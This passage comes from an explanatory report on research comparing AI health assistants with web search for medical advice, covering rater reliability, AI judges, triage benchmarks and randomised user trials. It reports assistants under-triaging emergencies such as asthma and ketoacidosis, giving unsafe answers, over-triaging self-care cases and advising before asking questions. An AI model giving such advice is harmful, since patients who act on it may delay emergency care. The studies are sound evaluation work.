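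The search figure counts a page as a failure if it never gives a clear yes or no. Among pages that gave a clear answer, 80% to 90% were right, so much of the gap came from pages a reader might have skipped. To allow for this, Fernández-Pichel and colleagues simulated two kinds of reader. A "lazy" reader accepted the first clear answer, usually after one or two results. A "diligent" reader kept reading until finding three clear answers, usually after four to six results, and took the majority view. The diligent reader made no fewer wrong decisions than the lazy one, and the models still did better overall than either reader.

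The wording of the prompt greatly affected some models' accuracy. On the 50 questions from 2022, ChatGPT was right 76% of the time when it received only the question, and 90% with added text that steered it towards reputable sources. An older model, text-davinci-002, fell from 76% to 48% when the prompt presented the question as coming from a non-expert. GPT-4 varied only between 86% and 88% on those questions, but scored 68% on the 2021 set even with the expert wording. The added text could matter as much as the choice between a search engine and a model. Ordinary users are unlikely to write such prompts, so the scores for the bare question better indicate the accuracy they would get.

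Search engines also did badly on the questions that every model got wrong. In the 2022 set, 60% of the top ten results were right on average, but only 4% were right for these questions. People who checked an assistant's answer with a search would often have found the same mistake and become more confident in it.

All these models are old. Newer ones may be less sensitive to wording and make fewer mistakes, so the 80% is a poor estimate for an assistant in late 2026.

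### Which text represents web search

A search returns many pages, so researchers have to decide which ones to rate. Smick and colleagues used the top page because many people rely on it. However, Srinivasan and colleagues found no clear link between rank and quality on Google or Yahoo, and on Bing the higher results tended to have lower DISCERN scores. The websites in their study also varied much more in quality than the four leaflets did, so the page a person opens may matter more than the average quality of search results.

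Researchers can also score only what Google displays before anyone clicks. *Clinical Accuracy of Large Language Models and Google Search Responses* did this in April 2023 with questions about postpartum depression. This fairly represents what people see if they read only the results page, but it lowers Google's score when the full explanation is one click away.

Averaging the scores of 20 pages has a different problem, because people read individual pages and can compare them. Someone who reads three pages might notice that two recommend seeing a doctor and one recommends a herbal remedy, and choose the doctor. That person could get better advice than the average score suggests or, like the simulated diligent reader, gain nothing from the extra reading.

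Most of these studies also leave out the AI summaries that many searches now include. For an assistant, the text to score would be a whole conversation, but Luo and colleagues sent no follow-up messages, and Smick and colleagues scored one reply to each question. Their scores therefore miss the corrections and new mistakes that a longer exchange can bring.

### When the raters disagree

Two people who use the same questionnaire can reach different scores. The original tests of the questionnaire, in *DISCERN* (1999), measured agreement on the overall rating with kappa, which is 0 if raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.53 for the expert panel, 0.40 for people who provide health information and 0.23 for members of self-help groups, the patients for whom the questionnaire was partly designed.

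Many differences between tools are smaller than the usual difference between raters. In *Assessing the quality of online resources for vascular neurosurgery*, two raters' scores for the same website differed by about 5 DISCERN points on average. *Evaluation and Comparison of Large Language Model Responses to Frequently Asked Questions* found a statistically significant difference between four assistants on questions about knee pain, but the best and worst medians were less than 2 points apart. The difference also disappeared when the researchers combined the four raters' scores differently. Nobody has established how many DISCERN points would make a practical difference to a reader.

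Smick and colleagues' specialists hardly agreed on which texts were accurate. The intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when raters consistently give some texts higher scores than others and close to 0 when they don't, was 0.11 for GPT-4 and 0.08 for Google. Most of GPT-4's scores were 5 or 6, which left few differences for raters to agree on, so its low correlation is less worrying. Google's scores ranged from 1 to 6, so its low correlation reflects real disagreement about which pages were wrong. Google's lower average may still be meaningful, but the ratings can't reliably identify the bad pages.

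The specialists did not see each other's scores, but they knew which tool had produced each text. One commented, "I thought I was going to come in biased against ChatGPT", and was surprised by how good the answers were. Expectations for or against a tool can affect a score. In the lupus study, two authors selected the questions and also rated the answers. Luo and colleagues hid the assistants' names, but their raters could still have guessed some of them from the citation style. A study of accuracy could make the tools harder to identify by copying pages and answers into the same plain format and removing the names and links, but it would then need to rate the sources separately.

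### AI models as raters

Experts are expensive, so researchers increasingly ask an AI model to do the scoring. Srinivasan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the same 75 websites as three human raters. It gave them 58.5 points on average, compared with 42.6 from the humans, which moved the average website from "fair" to "good". ChatGPT also ranked the websites very differently, so subtracting 16 points from each of its scores would not make them match the humans' scores. The correlation between its scores and the human average was only 0.20, while the correlations between the humans were about 0.9.

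In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined whether AI judges notice when a medical answer leaves out something important. They compared three models, including GPT-5 Mini, with clinicians on two sets of answers. The judges' AUC, the chance that a judge scores a complete answer higher than an incomplete one, ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where guessing gives 0.5. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers with the judges' help, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers.

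Even when an AI judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on the reason only 24.6% of the time. In one answer about exercise in pregnancy, the clinician noticed that there was no warning against weights that could fall on the abdomen. The AI judge's reason was that the answer lacked general warning signs and did not mention conditions that make exercise unsafe, such as pre-eclampsia. A developer who used the judge to improve the assistant would have fixed a different omission from the one the clinician noticed.

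AI judges may do better when given a clinician's list of what each answer should contain, the method Agnoli and colleagues used to grade Google's summaries. In DeLucia and colleagues' tests, judges with such lists reached an AUC of 0.85 to 0.93. But an AI model had used the same lists to decide which answers counted as complete, so DeLucia and colleagues excluded these results as circular. The study did not test the strongest models of late 2026, which may be better judges. Researchers can check how well AI judges perform by having clinicians score a sample of the answers, then comparing the clinicians' reasons and total scores with the AI judges'.

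### From better information to less harmful decisions

We can infer less harmful decisions from a higher quality score only if several assumptions hold. One is that higher-scoring advice is more accurate. That assumption is doubtful for DISCERN and the JAMA criteria, as the migraine page shows. It is more plausible for specialists' ratings and for questions with known answers.

We also have to assume that users would receive the text that the experts scored. But people like Nadia may leave out details that a researcher's question includes. Assistants can give different answers to the same question, and Luo and colleagues collected only one answer per question.

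Patients also have to take from the text what the experts saw in it, and a frightened patient may not know which sentence in a long answer matters. One of Smick and colleagues' reviewers worried that patients would struggle with GPT-4's language and found Google's pages simpler. People can ask an assistant to simplify its answer, though, and when Li and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write at a sixth-grade level, its readability improved significantly. Still, many of the students in Pogacar and colleagues' study failed to give the right answer even after seeing mostly correct search results.

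To improve decisions, advice also has to change what people would otherwise do. Suppose that 70% of people would choose the right care without help, and that half of those who read advice follow it while the rest keep their first choice. If an assistant's advice is right 90% of the time, 80% of its users will choose correctly. If a search engine's advice is right 75% of the time, 72.5% of its users will. The advice differs in accuracy by 15 percentage points, but the decisions differ by only 7.5. If people distrusted the assistant so much that only a tenth followed its advice, 72% would choose correctly, slightly fewer than with search.

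Finally, more correct answers have to mean less harm. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues asked models "Can bleach prevent COVID-19?" The official answer is yes, because bleach disinfects surfaces. Models that replied that people should not swallow bleach were marked wrong, although that reply could protect someone thinking of drinking it. GPT-4 also lost a mark for suggesting that evening primrose oil may help eczema, a mistake that would usually do little harm beyond wasting money on the oil. Telling someone with Nadia's symptoms to rest in a dark room could kill them, but it would also count as one mistake.

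Average scores are especially bad at showing rare, severe mistakes. In Smick and colleagues' study, seven of the 84 accuracy ratings for Google's pages were in the two lowest categories, and none of GPT-4's were. That may matter more than the difference in averages, but GPT-4 gave only 21 answers. Even if 13% of its answers to such questions were seriously wrong, a sample that small would have about a 5% chance of including none of them. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* checked for unsafe advice about nerve pain from diabetes and found some from all five assistants it tested. Estimating how often assistants give unsafe advice requires many more cases, chosen because a wrong answer would be dangerous.

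## Testing assistants for dangerous advice without users

In a model-alone test, researchers give an assistant many medical cases, with no member of the public involved, and score its advice for dangerous mistakes.

### How researchers build a test

Many researchers write vignettes or take them from textbooks, which gives clear cases with a known diagnosis. Others collect messages people have posted online, which are vaguer and closer to what assistants receive. Doctors then decide on a reference answer for each case, usually by classifying it separately and discussing disagreements. They sometimes accept two answers. For example, someone with a suspected blood clot in the leg might reasonably go to an emergency department at once or see a doctor within a day or two.

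The prompt can be the patient's message alone, or it can add instructions, such as a list of urgency levels to choose from. A list makes scoring easy, but ordinary users don't provide one. If the assistant answers in free text, a doctor or another AI model has to judge which level it recommends. Because an assistant's answers vary, careful researchers run each case several times, each time in a new conversation.

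Evaluators need separate rates of under-triage and over-triage for each level of urgency, because no answer can over-triage an emergency or under-triage a case that needs only self-care. If a test set contains few emergencies, the overall under-triage rate can be low even when the assistant misses most of them. Some newer scoring schemes, such as the one in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), also grade the questions a tool asks and how easily a patient could understand the tool.

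### The ChatGPT Health test

The best-known test of this kind examined ChatGPT Health, a health service within ChatGPT, days after its launch in January 2026. The service ran on GPT-5-mini at the time. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) used 30 scenarios written by clinicians. Each scenario had two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood tests, making 60 vignettes. The team ran each vignette under 16 conditions, which produced 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and gender, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether something made it hard to get care.

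Half of the vignettes had a single correct answer:

| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

The 52% is 33 of 64 responses, which cover two scenarios: a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. The asthma scenario accounts for 28 of the 33 failures. In the failures, ChatGPT Health typically recognised the problem but advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Its explanations for the asthma case often mentioned that the patient could still speak in full sentences. In the diabetes scenario, it under-triaged the patient in 5 of 16 responses when the message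 included test results and in none when it didn't, partly because it treated some of the results as reassuring.

The team later added four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the main artery from the heart. ChatGPT Health told the patient to go to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Adding these responses to those for the original emergencies lowers the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often ChatGPT Health tells real users with an emergency to wait, because the researchers chose the mix of emergencies.

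A relative's reassurance had little effect on the clear cases. In the borderline cases, which had two acceptable answers, the recommendation changed in 13% of responses with the reassurance, usually towards less urgent care, compared with 3% without it. Race, gender and obstacles to care had no significant effect, but the test was too small to rule out important differences.

### Objections to the test

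One reviewer objected in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026) that the 16 conditions hardly changed the answers, so the researchers had not really tested the service 960 times. The same problem affects the confidence interval for the 52%. It would run from 39% to 64% if the 64 emergency responses were independent, but they cover only two diagnoses, so even that wide range is a poor guide to other emergencies.

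Another reviewer doubted that tidy vignettes resemble what people write, and thought people in a real emergency would be more likely to call an ambulance. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that complete, well-organised information probably makes the task easier, so performance in real life is unlikely to be better. According to Pulse, OpenAI said that the study did not reflect how people typically use the service and that the company continuously updates the model.

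The strongest argument against treating the test as a best case is that its prompt prevented a normal conversation. The prompt required the assistant to use only the information in the message and choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this mattered by running the same 60 vignettes through six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows the under-triage rates for the four original emergency vignettes.

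| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | One of four letters | 21% |

The AI judges classified every under-triage answer in the third row as recommending a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours, but many of these answers were more cautious than that. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones immediately, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. A doctor who reviewed a sample considered such advice safe. How well it works could depend on whether the patient owns a meter and reads the whole answer or remembers only "get seen today".

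The doctor also disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department, so some of the reported failures may come from a dispute about the right answer. That objection is weaker for the version with measurements, because they included a raised carbon dioxide level. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite clinical guidelines under which this, together with the patient's other readings, is a sign of approaching respiratory failure.

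Models can also do better when they answer in free text. With a different asthma case, three models recommended emergency care in 0% to 24% of runs when they had to choose a lettered answer, and in every run when they could answer freely. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the models directly, without ChatGPT Health's settings, so their results can't show how that service would have done in another format. They do show that a single under-triage rate means little unless readers know the prompt and scoring method used.

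### Recognising an emergency and acting on it

A model that misses an emergency may have failed to recognise it, or may have recognised it and still chosen a milder recommendation. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) investigated this difference in three small models whose internal workings researchers can inspect. While a model was processing a case, a simple statistical classifier could use the model's internal activity to separate emergencies from other cases almost perfectly, whatever the answer format. The signal was weaker just before the model chose a lettered answer. This suggests that some failures arise when the model selects an answer, although much larger commercial models may work differently.

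Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion from the models' outputs alone. They asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate conversation, for a recommendation. All the models ranked the cases well by probability, with AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99, but they differed in how high the probability had to be before they recommended going to hospital.

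Decision theory gives a rule for this. If a missed emergency costs M and an unnecessary referral costs U, a model should recommend emergency care when the probability of an emergency is above

U / (U + M)

If missing an emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the threshold is 1 in 11. With the invented severities used earlier, 100 points for a late emergency and 5 for an unnecessary visit, it is 1 in 21.

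ChatGPT Health caught 48% of the emergencies and sent about 10% of the other cases to the emergency department. On the same cases, GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro caught 94% to 100%, with false alarm rates of 12% to 28%. Yamin and colleagues then told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral. The share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in false alarms.

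A developer may be able to prevent many failures by stating how much worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm. But the choice of threshold doesn't explain everything, because ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probability estimates would have allowed at the same false alarm rate. The version that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested is no longer available, and OpenAI has not published its instructions, so outsiders can't find out why. The newer models' good results also come from the same two emergencies.

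### Physicians' judgements of everyday questions

Advice can be dangerous even when the question isn't about urgency, for example if it recommends the wrong medicine. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), Draelos, Afreen and colleagues asked four assistants the same 222 questions through their public websites, mostly in late 2024. The questions covered adult medicine, children's health and women's health, and included "How do you treat a baby with a high fever?" Doctors judged the 888 responses without knowing which assistant had written them.

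A response counted as unsafe if any part of it could harm a patient who acted on it. One example in the rating instructions was a recommendation to drink salty broth when ill, which could harm a one-week-old baby. The share of unsafe responses ranged from 5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13% for GPT-4o and Llama. Between 22% and 43% of responses were "problematic", a broader category that also included responses that missed a critical fact or failed to ask a necessary question.

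Only one doctor judged each question, so the study can't show how often another would have agreed. "Could harm" also covers everything from a small chance of a rash to a likely death. Estimating expected harm would require separate ratings of probability and severity, as well as data on how many people follow such advice.

Penn State's *Calling Doctor GPT* describes a study presented in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability. In a competition, 34 students and staff wrote 212 prompts about real or imaginary health problems and submitted them with the answers they received from GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Llama 3. Nine physicians reviewed the answers and found that 76.2% contained accurate information. The researchers put the error rate at roughly double that of physicians, but a fair comparison would need physicians to answer the same prompts. Participants also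 had a reason to submit unusual cases, because there were prizes for the most accurate answers and for the one most likely to cause harm. The models were already old when the study appeared.

### Comparing versions and newer models

Giving the same cases to old and new models can show whether the new ones give better advice. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 OpenAI models on 45 real cases from an online community, ten times each. Newer models were not more accurate overall. The best model, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time, and the worst, GPT-4.1 nano, was right 44% of the time.

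Accuracy is a poor guide to safety here. The set has 2 emergencies, 30 cases that need a non-urgent appointment and 13 that need only self-care. A program that always recommended a non-urgent appointment would score 67%, better than many of the models, while missing both emergencies. The types of error also differ between models:

| Model | Correct, of 450 | Over-triage | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
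| o4-mini-high | 310 | 96 | 44 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 233 | 216 | 1 |

The older o4-mini-high is much more accurate, but GPT-5.2 does better if one under-triage error is at least 2.8 times as bad as one over-triage error. None of the 44 under-triage errors involved an emergency, so giving under-triage a much higher weight would be hard to justify. Only GPT-5 ever got the two emergencies wrong, in 3 of 20 runs with reasoning and 2 of 20 without.

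The ten repeats show how much of the error is due to chance. On each case, GPT-4.5 was either right every time or wrong every time, so anyone who sent it a case it got wrong would have received bad advice. o4-mini-high gave both right and wrong answers on 44% of cases. Taking the least urgent of the ten answers raised average accuracy across the models by 4 percentage points, mainly by reducing over-triage. But with this method, one wrong answer in ten is enough to miss an emergency, and GPT-5 would have missed at least one of the two emergencies.

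In August 2026, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026), in *CARE-Bench*, reported a test with more urgent cases. They rebuilt real consultations as messages that reveal information in stages, and decided what an assistant should do at each stage. These results are for 269 messages, 51 of which called for urgent care, with no added instructions:

| Model | Urgent cases missed | Other cases sent to urgent care |
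|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 6% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20% | 10% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 37% | 6% |

A brief instruction to be safe and action-oriented cut GPT-5.5's missed cases to 10% but raised Gemini Flash Lite's to 20%. With 51 urgent messages, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. Hua and colleagues also limited answers to about 225 words, which may have cut off some recommendations. They used GPT-5.5 both to help write the cases and to classify the answers.

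Published tests lag behind new models. One of the most recent, *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026), used 453 conversations about emergencies from HealthBench. OpenAI's GPT Sol recommended immediate emergency care in 3 of the 134 conversations where nobody needed it, and GPT Luna did so in 6. In another 180 conversations, the right advice depended on further information, but Sol still recommended immediate emergency care in 30 and Luna in 63. These models may therefore raise few false alarms in clear cases but recommend emergency care without enough information in unclear ones.

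### Comparing assistants with laypeople

*Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of decisions about where to seek care. Accuracy ranged from 57.8% to 76.0% for language models, from 47.3% to 62.4% for people without medical training, and from 11.5% to 90.0% for symptom checkers. The studies used different cases, and the mix of cases alone can change which group does better, so the gap of about 12 points between the midpoints of the models' and laypeople's ranges is not a reliable estimate of how much better models are.

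The review also gives average accuracy by urgency. Models were right in 66.7% of emergencies, 94.1% of non-emergency cases that needed a doctor and 10.8% of self-care cases. The figures for laypeople were 67.9%, 70.8% and 35.6%. Applying these rates to three sets of cases gives very different results:

| Emergency / non-emergency / self-care | Models | Laypeople | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% / 67% / 29% (the 45 real cases) | 69% | 61% | +8 |
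| Equal thirds | 57% | 58% | −1 |
| 10% / 30% / 60% | 41% | 49% | −8 |

Even this calculation assumes that the cases within each level were equally difficult, which nobody checked across the studies. The results also depend on the scoring rules. The review's highest figure for laypeople is well below the 74.5% that Levine and Mehrotra reported with neighbouring levels combined. Since the review includes their study, it must have used a stricter score.

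A fair comparison of laypeople and models uses the same cases and scoring for both. One of the 19 studies in the review did this, with 198 laypeople and five models. Most of the others had weak methods, often because they used clear-cut invented cases. All the models in the review are old, so its 10.8% figure for self-care may not describe current assistants.

### What an estimate of marginal risk still needs

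To compare an assistant with web search, researchers need to put the same cases through a search engine and score the results. Draelos and colleagues nearly had what they needed to do this, because their questions came from a search engine's lists of common queries. If their doctors had also judged the top search results, without knowing the source, we would know whether an unsafe rate of 5% to 13% is better or worse than that of the pages people used to read.

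HealthBench could also be used to compare assistants with Google's AI summaries, which Agnoli and colleagues tested on the benchmark's emergency questions. The test of GPT Sol and Luna also used HealthBench conversations but sorted answers into three categories, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable. Giving the assistants and the summaries the same questions and scoring their answers by the same rule would take few resources.

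Such a test would still compare only the advice, since it has no users to decide which symptoms to mention, when to stop reading or whether to follow the advice. In the Oxford trial, people using the models did far worse than the models alone. People can also do better than the advice they get. A woman whose asthma is getting worse may go to hospital despite advice to wait, especially if she has had a bad attack before.

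*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined real messages that people in four countries of the Global South sent to ChatGPT. An AI judge rated each reply for its safeguards and for the likelihood and severity of harm. One of the researchers read a sample and found a specific failure in all 128 conversations that the judge labelled high-risk. Using real conversations meant that the questions were in users' own words, but the conversations don't show what the users did next or what a search would have told them.

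### What model-alone tests do well

Model-alone tests are much better than user studies at finding rare failures. If an assistant makes no mistakes on 3,000 independent cases, we can be about 95% confident that its failure rate on such cases is below 1 in 1,000. A computer can run 3,000 cases in an afternoon, while a trial would need thousands of participants to do the same. The cases have to be different from one another, though. ChatGPT Health's 128 correct responses to textbook emergencies came from only four scenarios, so they are weaker evidence than correct responses to 128 independent cases would be.

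Researchers can also change one detail of a case and test the assistant again. Ramaswamy and colleagues did this with a case in which a patient reported suicidal thoughts and had identified a method. ChatGPT Health showed a crisis support message in all 16 responses when the prompt contained only symptoms and history, but in none when it also contained test results. A developer can fix this unexpected failure without waiting for someone to be harmed.

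A fixed set of cases also lets a developer check every update before release and catch a gradual decline. CARE-Bench restricts access to about half of its test messages to keep them out of training data.

### Simulated patients

Some researchers replace the user with a second AI model, which is given a patient's history and answers the assistant's questions. Unlike a vignette, a simulated patient can withhold a fact until the assistant asks for it. This matters because models often don't ask. In CARE-Bench, when the right response was to ask for more information, models did so only 19% of the time, or 33.5% with the added instruction.

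Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, began conversations with vague messages such as "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning," sent by a patient with diabetes who has skipped an insulin injection and may have ketoacidosis. They tested three models on four such cases. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the model's first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. No model asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or medication. Instructing the models to ask questions first eliminated the early advice, but only one of the three then asked about illness or medication. In versions of two cases with simulated patients, the instruction also did not reliably get the models to draw out the decisive facts. Because each of the four cases was run only once per model, the results show that the problem exists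 but not how common it is.

*MEDPI* (Fajardo, Proniakin and colleagues, 2026) used a larger simulation, with 366 simulated patients who had artificial medical records. Software gave each patient memories based on their record and updated their scores for 27 emotions, such as anxiety and relief, during the conversation. Nine models held 7,097 conversations with these patients, and AI judges scored the conversations on up to 105 points. GPT-5 was among the best, but scored only 60% to 70% for core medical competence and for patient safety and care. The researchers told the models to act as doctors and start the conversation, so the test resembles a medical appointment more than someone typing a question to an assistant.

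Fajardo and colleagues criticise earlier simulated patients for cooperating too readily and revealing important facts too soon. A simulated patient also feels no pain and has no hospital bill, and it may read every word of a long answer. Researchers can easily make it stop reading early or ignore advice, but they have to choose how often, and those rates largely determine the result. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest writing the patient's answers in advance instead. Assistants that ask the same question then get the same information, but a script can't cover every question.

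Researchers can check simulated patients by giving the same cases to real people and comparing which details each group mentions, when they end the conversation and what they decide. If the two groups behave alike, simulated patients could be used to test each new version of an assistant between user studies. They could also be given a search engine, to compare the assistant with web search. But the language model playing the patient may be much better than a worried person at picking out the one warning on a page of results, which could make web search look safer than it is.

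## Studies that give people an assistant or a search engine

To find out how a tool changes people's decisions, researchers have to study people using it. In the most informative studies, researchers randomly assign people to use an assistant or a search engine, then compare the two groups' decisions.

### What random assignment measures

Because random assignment makes large groups alike on average, the search group's decisions show roughly what the assistant group would have decided after a search. Suppose researchers give each decision a severity score, which is 0 for a right decision and higher for a worse mistake. Their estimate of marginal risk per person is then

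average score with the assistant − average score with search

User studies cover what people tell the tool and what they take from its answer, which quality ratings and tests of the model alone leave out. But participants usually only have to say what they would do, while someone in Nadia's situation has to act.

Most trials report the share of correct answers instead of a severity score. Random assignment also gives the assistant to people who would never have chosen it, and some of them may use it badly. The results are therefore a good guide for a health service that might recommend an assistant to everyone, but a weaker guide to how assistants affect people who already prefer them.

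Few randomised studies exist. The best known is the Oxford trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models for Navigation* (Simmich, 2025) compared Microsoft's assistant Copilot with Google. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT with the symptom checker Ada. A ClinicalTrials.Veeva registry entry, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, describes a much larger trial of the Chinese assistant DeepSeek. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, compared assistants that interview people about their symptoms with one that lets them lead the conversation.

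| Study | People | Assistant | Compared with | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, late 2024 | 1,298 in the UK | GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ | Any usual source, mostly search | Name the condition and choose care for written cases |
| Queensland, November 2024 to January 2025 | 97 | Copilot, free version | Google | Find health services, rules and contact details |
| Germany, March 2024 | 600 | ChatGPT | Ada | Choose care before and after reading advice |
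| China, April to July 2025 | 6,360 | DeepSeek v3 or r1 | Search engines | Give diagnoses and choose care before and after using the tool |
| Google, June 2025 to April 2026 | 13,917 in the US | Gemini 2.0 Flash, told to interview people | Gemini 2.0 Flash, led by the user | Describe one's own symptoms |

### Assistants compared with search

The Oxford researchers worked with doctors to write 10 scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. Participants said what might explain the symptoms and where they would seek help. The control group could use any source they liked, including the National Health Service website or their own experience. According to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026), people using a model identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%, the latter no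 better than the control group. People using other sources were better at identifying a condition, doing so in more than 40% of cases, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

For marginal risk, the action people choose matters more than the condition they name. But going to hospital with a cold and staying at home with a haemorrhage each count as one error in the 44.2% figure, so it doesn't measure how much harm the wrong choices would do.

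The trial compares model users with people following their usual habits, which are close to web search but not the same. Comparing model users only with control participants who used Google would not solve this. Those participants chose to search, perhaps because they were less sure of the answer, so the comparison would no longer be randomized. Some of them may also have read AI-written text, because Google was introducing its AI summaries in more countries during 2024.

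The Queensland study did assign people to a search engine, but its tasks involved navigating the health system, not triage. One scenario described Hamid, who uses a wheelchair after a car accident, can't drive and struggles with English. Participants had to work out what would make him eligible for a mobility allowance and which number to call. Copilot users averaged 68.2% across all tasks and Google users 65.9%.

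| Task | Copilot | Google | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telehealth physiotherapy clinics found, up to 2 | 1.47 | 1.40 | +0.07 (−0.22 to 0.34) |
| Aged care providers found, up to 2 | 1.20 | 1.12 | +0.08 (−0.27 to 0.42) |
| Named the aged care application service | 84% | 58% | +26 points (8 to 42) |
| Eligibility criteria listed, up to 6 | 4.67 | 3.43 | +1.24 (0.49 to 1.91) |
| Gave a correct helpline number | 64% | 79% | −16 points (−33 to 3) |
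| Fully identified a mental health centre | 53% | 69% | Odds ratio 0.5 (0.2 to 1.1) |
| Fully identified a travel subsidy | 86% | 80% | Odds ratio 1.6 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Gave correct contact details for an agency | 40% | 50% | −10 points (−29 to 10) |

An odds ratio below 1 favours Google. Copilot users did better at naming the application service and listing the criteria, and only these two differences are too large to attribute to chance. Google users did better on all three tasks that asked for a phone number, an address or contact details, but chance could explain each difference.

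The scoring probably helped Copilot. Two researchers, who did not know which tool each person had used, gave points for correct information but took none away for wrong information. Someone who named two suitable clinics and a third that had closed would still get full marks. Copilot users also wrote longer answers (a median of 158 characters, compared with 65), perhaps because they could paste in its replies, and longer answers have more chances to include something correct. The study can't measure harm because, as Simmich acknowledges, its scores measure whether people can obtain correct information, not whether they also pick up false information.

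The Chinese trial comes closest to the comparison needed here. It follows Levine and Mehrotra's design, in which participants answer 48 vignettes before and after using a tool, but adds a group that uses an AI assistant. The search group could use engines such as Baidu, Google or Bing but not AI chatbots, according to Syfrah (2025). The researchers also gave the vignettes to 33 physicians and to four models working alone. The trial ended on 1 July 2025, but its results do not seem to have come out yet.

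In one study, the researchers excluded people in the search group who finished in under 180 seconds, but people in the assistant group who finished in under 360 seconds. They possibly set a higher limit for the assistant group because waiting for and reading an assistant's replies takes time, and someone who finished quickly may not have used it properly. But the exclusions deserve close attention, because people who took between three and six minutes were removed only from the assistant group, and they may differ from slower participants.

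Excluding quick participants from only the assistant group could bias the comparison. In a made-up example, the two tools are equally good, and in each group 30% of people take three to six minutes and choose the right care 60% of the time, while the other 70% take longer and choose correctly 75% of the time. The search group keeps everyone and scores 70.5%. The assistant group keeps only the slower people and scores 75%, so the assistant wrongly appears 4.5 percentage points better. If the quick participants were more knowledgeable, the bias would favour search instead. The researchers could check for this bias by analysing everyone they randomised or by applying the same time limit to both groups.

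Another weakness is that the team first submitted the trial to the registry in November 2025, more than four months after the last participant had finished. The registration therefore can't show that the researchers chose the main outcomes before they saw the data, as registering beforehand would have.

### Whether the Oxford models are too old

The models in the Oxford trial were current in late 2024, but newer ones had overtaken them by the time the results appeared. A GP who co-authored the trial replies in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions for triage suggest the same problems remain. Adam Mahdi, who runs the Oxford lab, told Science News that the models were already so accurate that improving their medical knowledge would be difficult, and that "the problem was interaction with people".

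Mahdi's point is convincing for naming conditions but less so for choosing care. When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models identified 94.9% of the conditions, so a newer model could hardly do better. But they recommended the right course of action in only 56.3% of cases. Participants who passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly would still have been wrong in more than 40% of cases. A model that gave better triage advice could therefore improve people's decisions even if they used it in the same way.

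The GP's reply also depends on how researchers tested the newer versions. Ramaswamy and colleagues' test of ChatGPT Health, for example, found serious triage mistakes in a newer product, but no member of the public took part, so it can't show whether people still leave out symptoms or overlook the important part of an answer. If newer models ask for missing details more often, as OpenAI reports, the biggest improvement may be in how people and assistants interact.

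No published trial seems to have compared a 2026 model with web search, so a new one would be needed to settle the question. The Oxford team plans similar studies in other countries and languages, and over time, according to Reuters. In February, Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced a randomised study by Google and the care provider Included Health in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. That study concerns AI used in virtual medical care, so it addresses a different question from whether someone at home should use an assistant or a search engine.

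### When average accuracy stays the same

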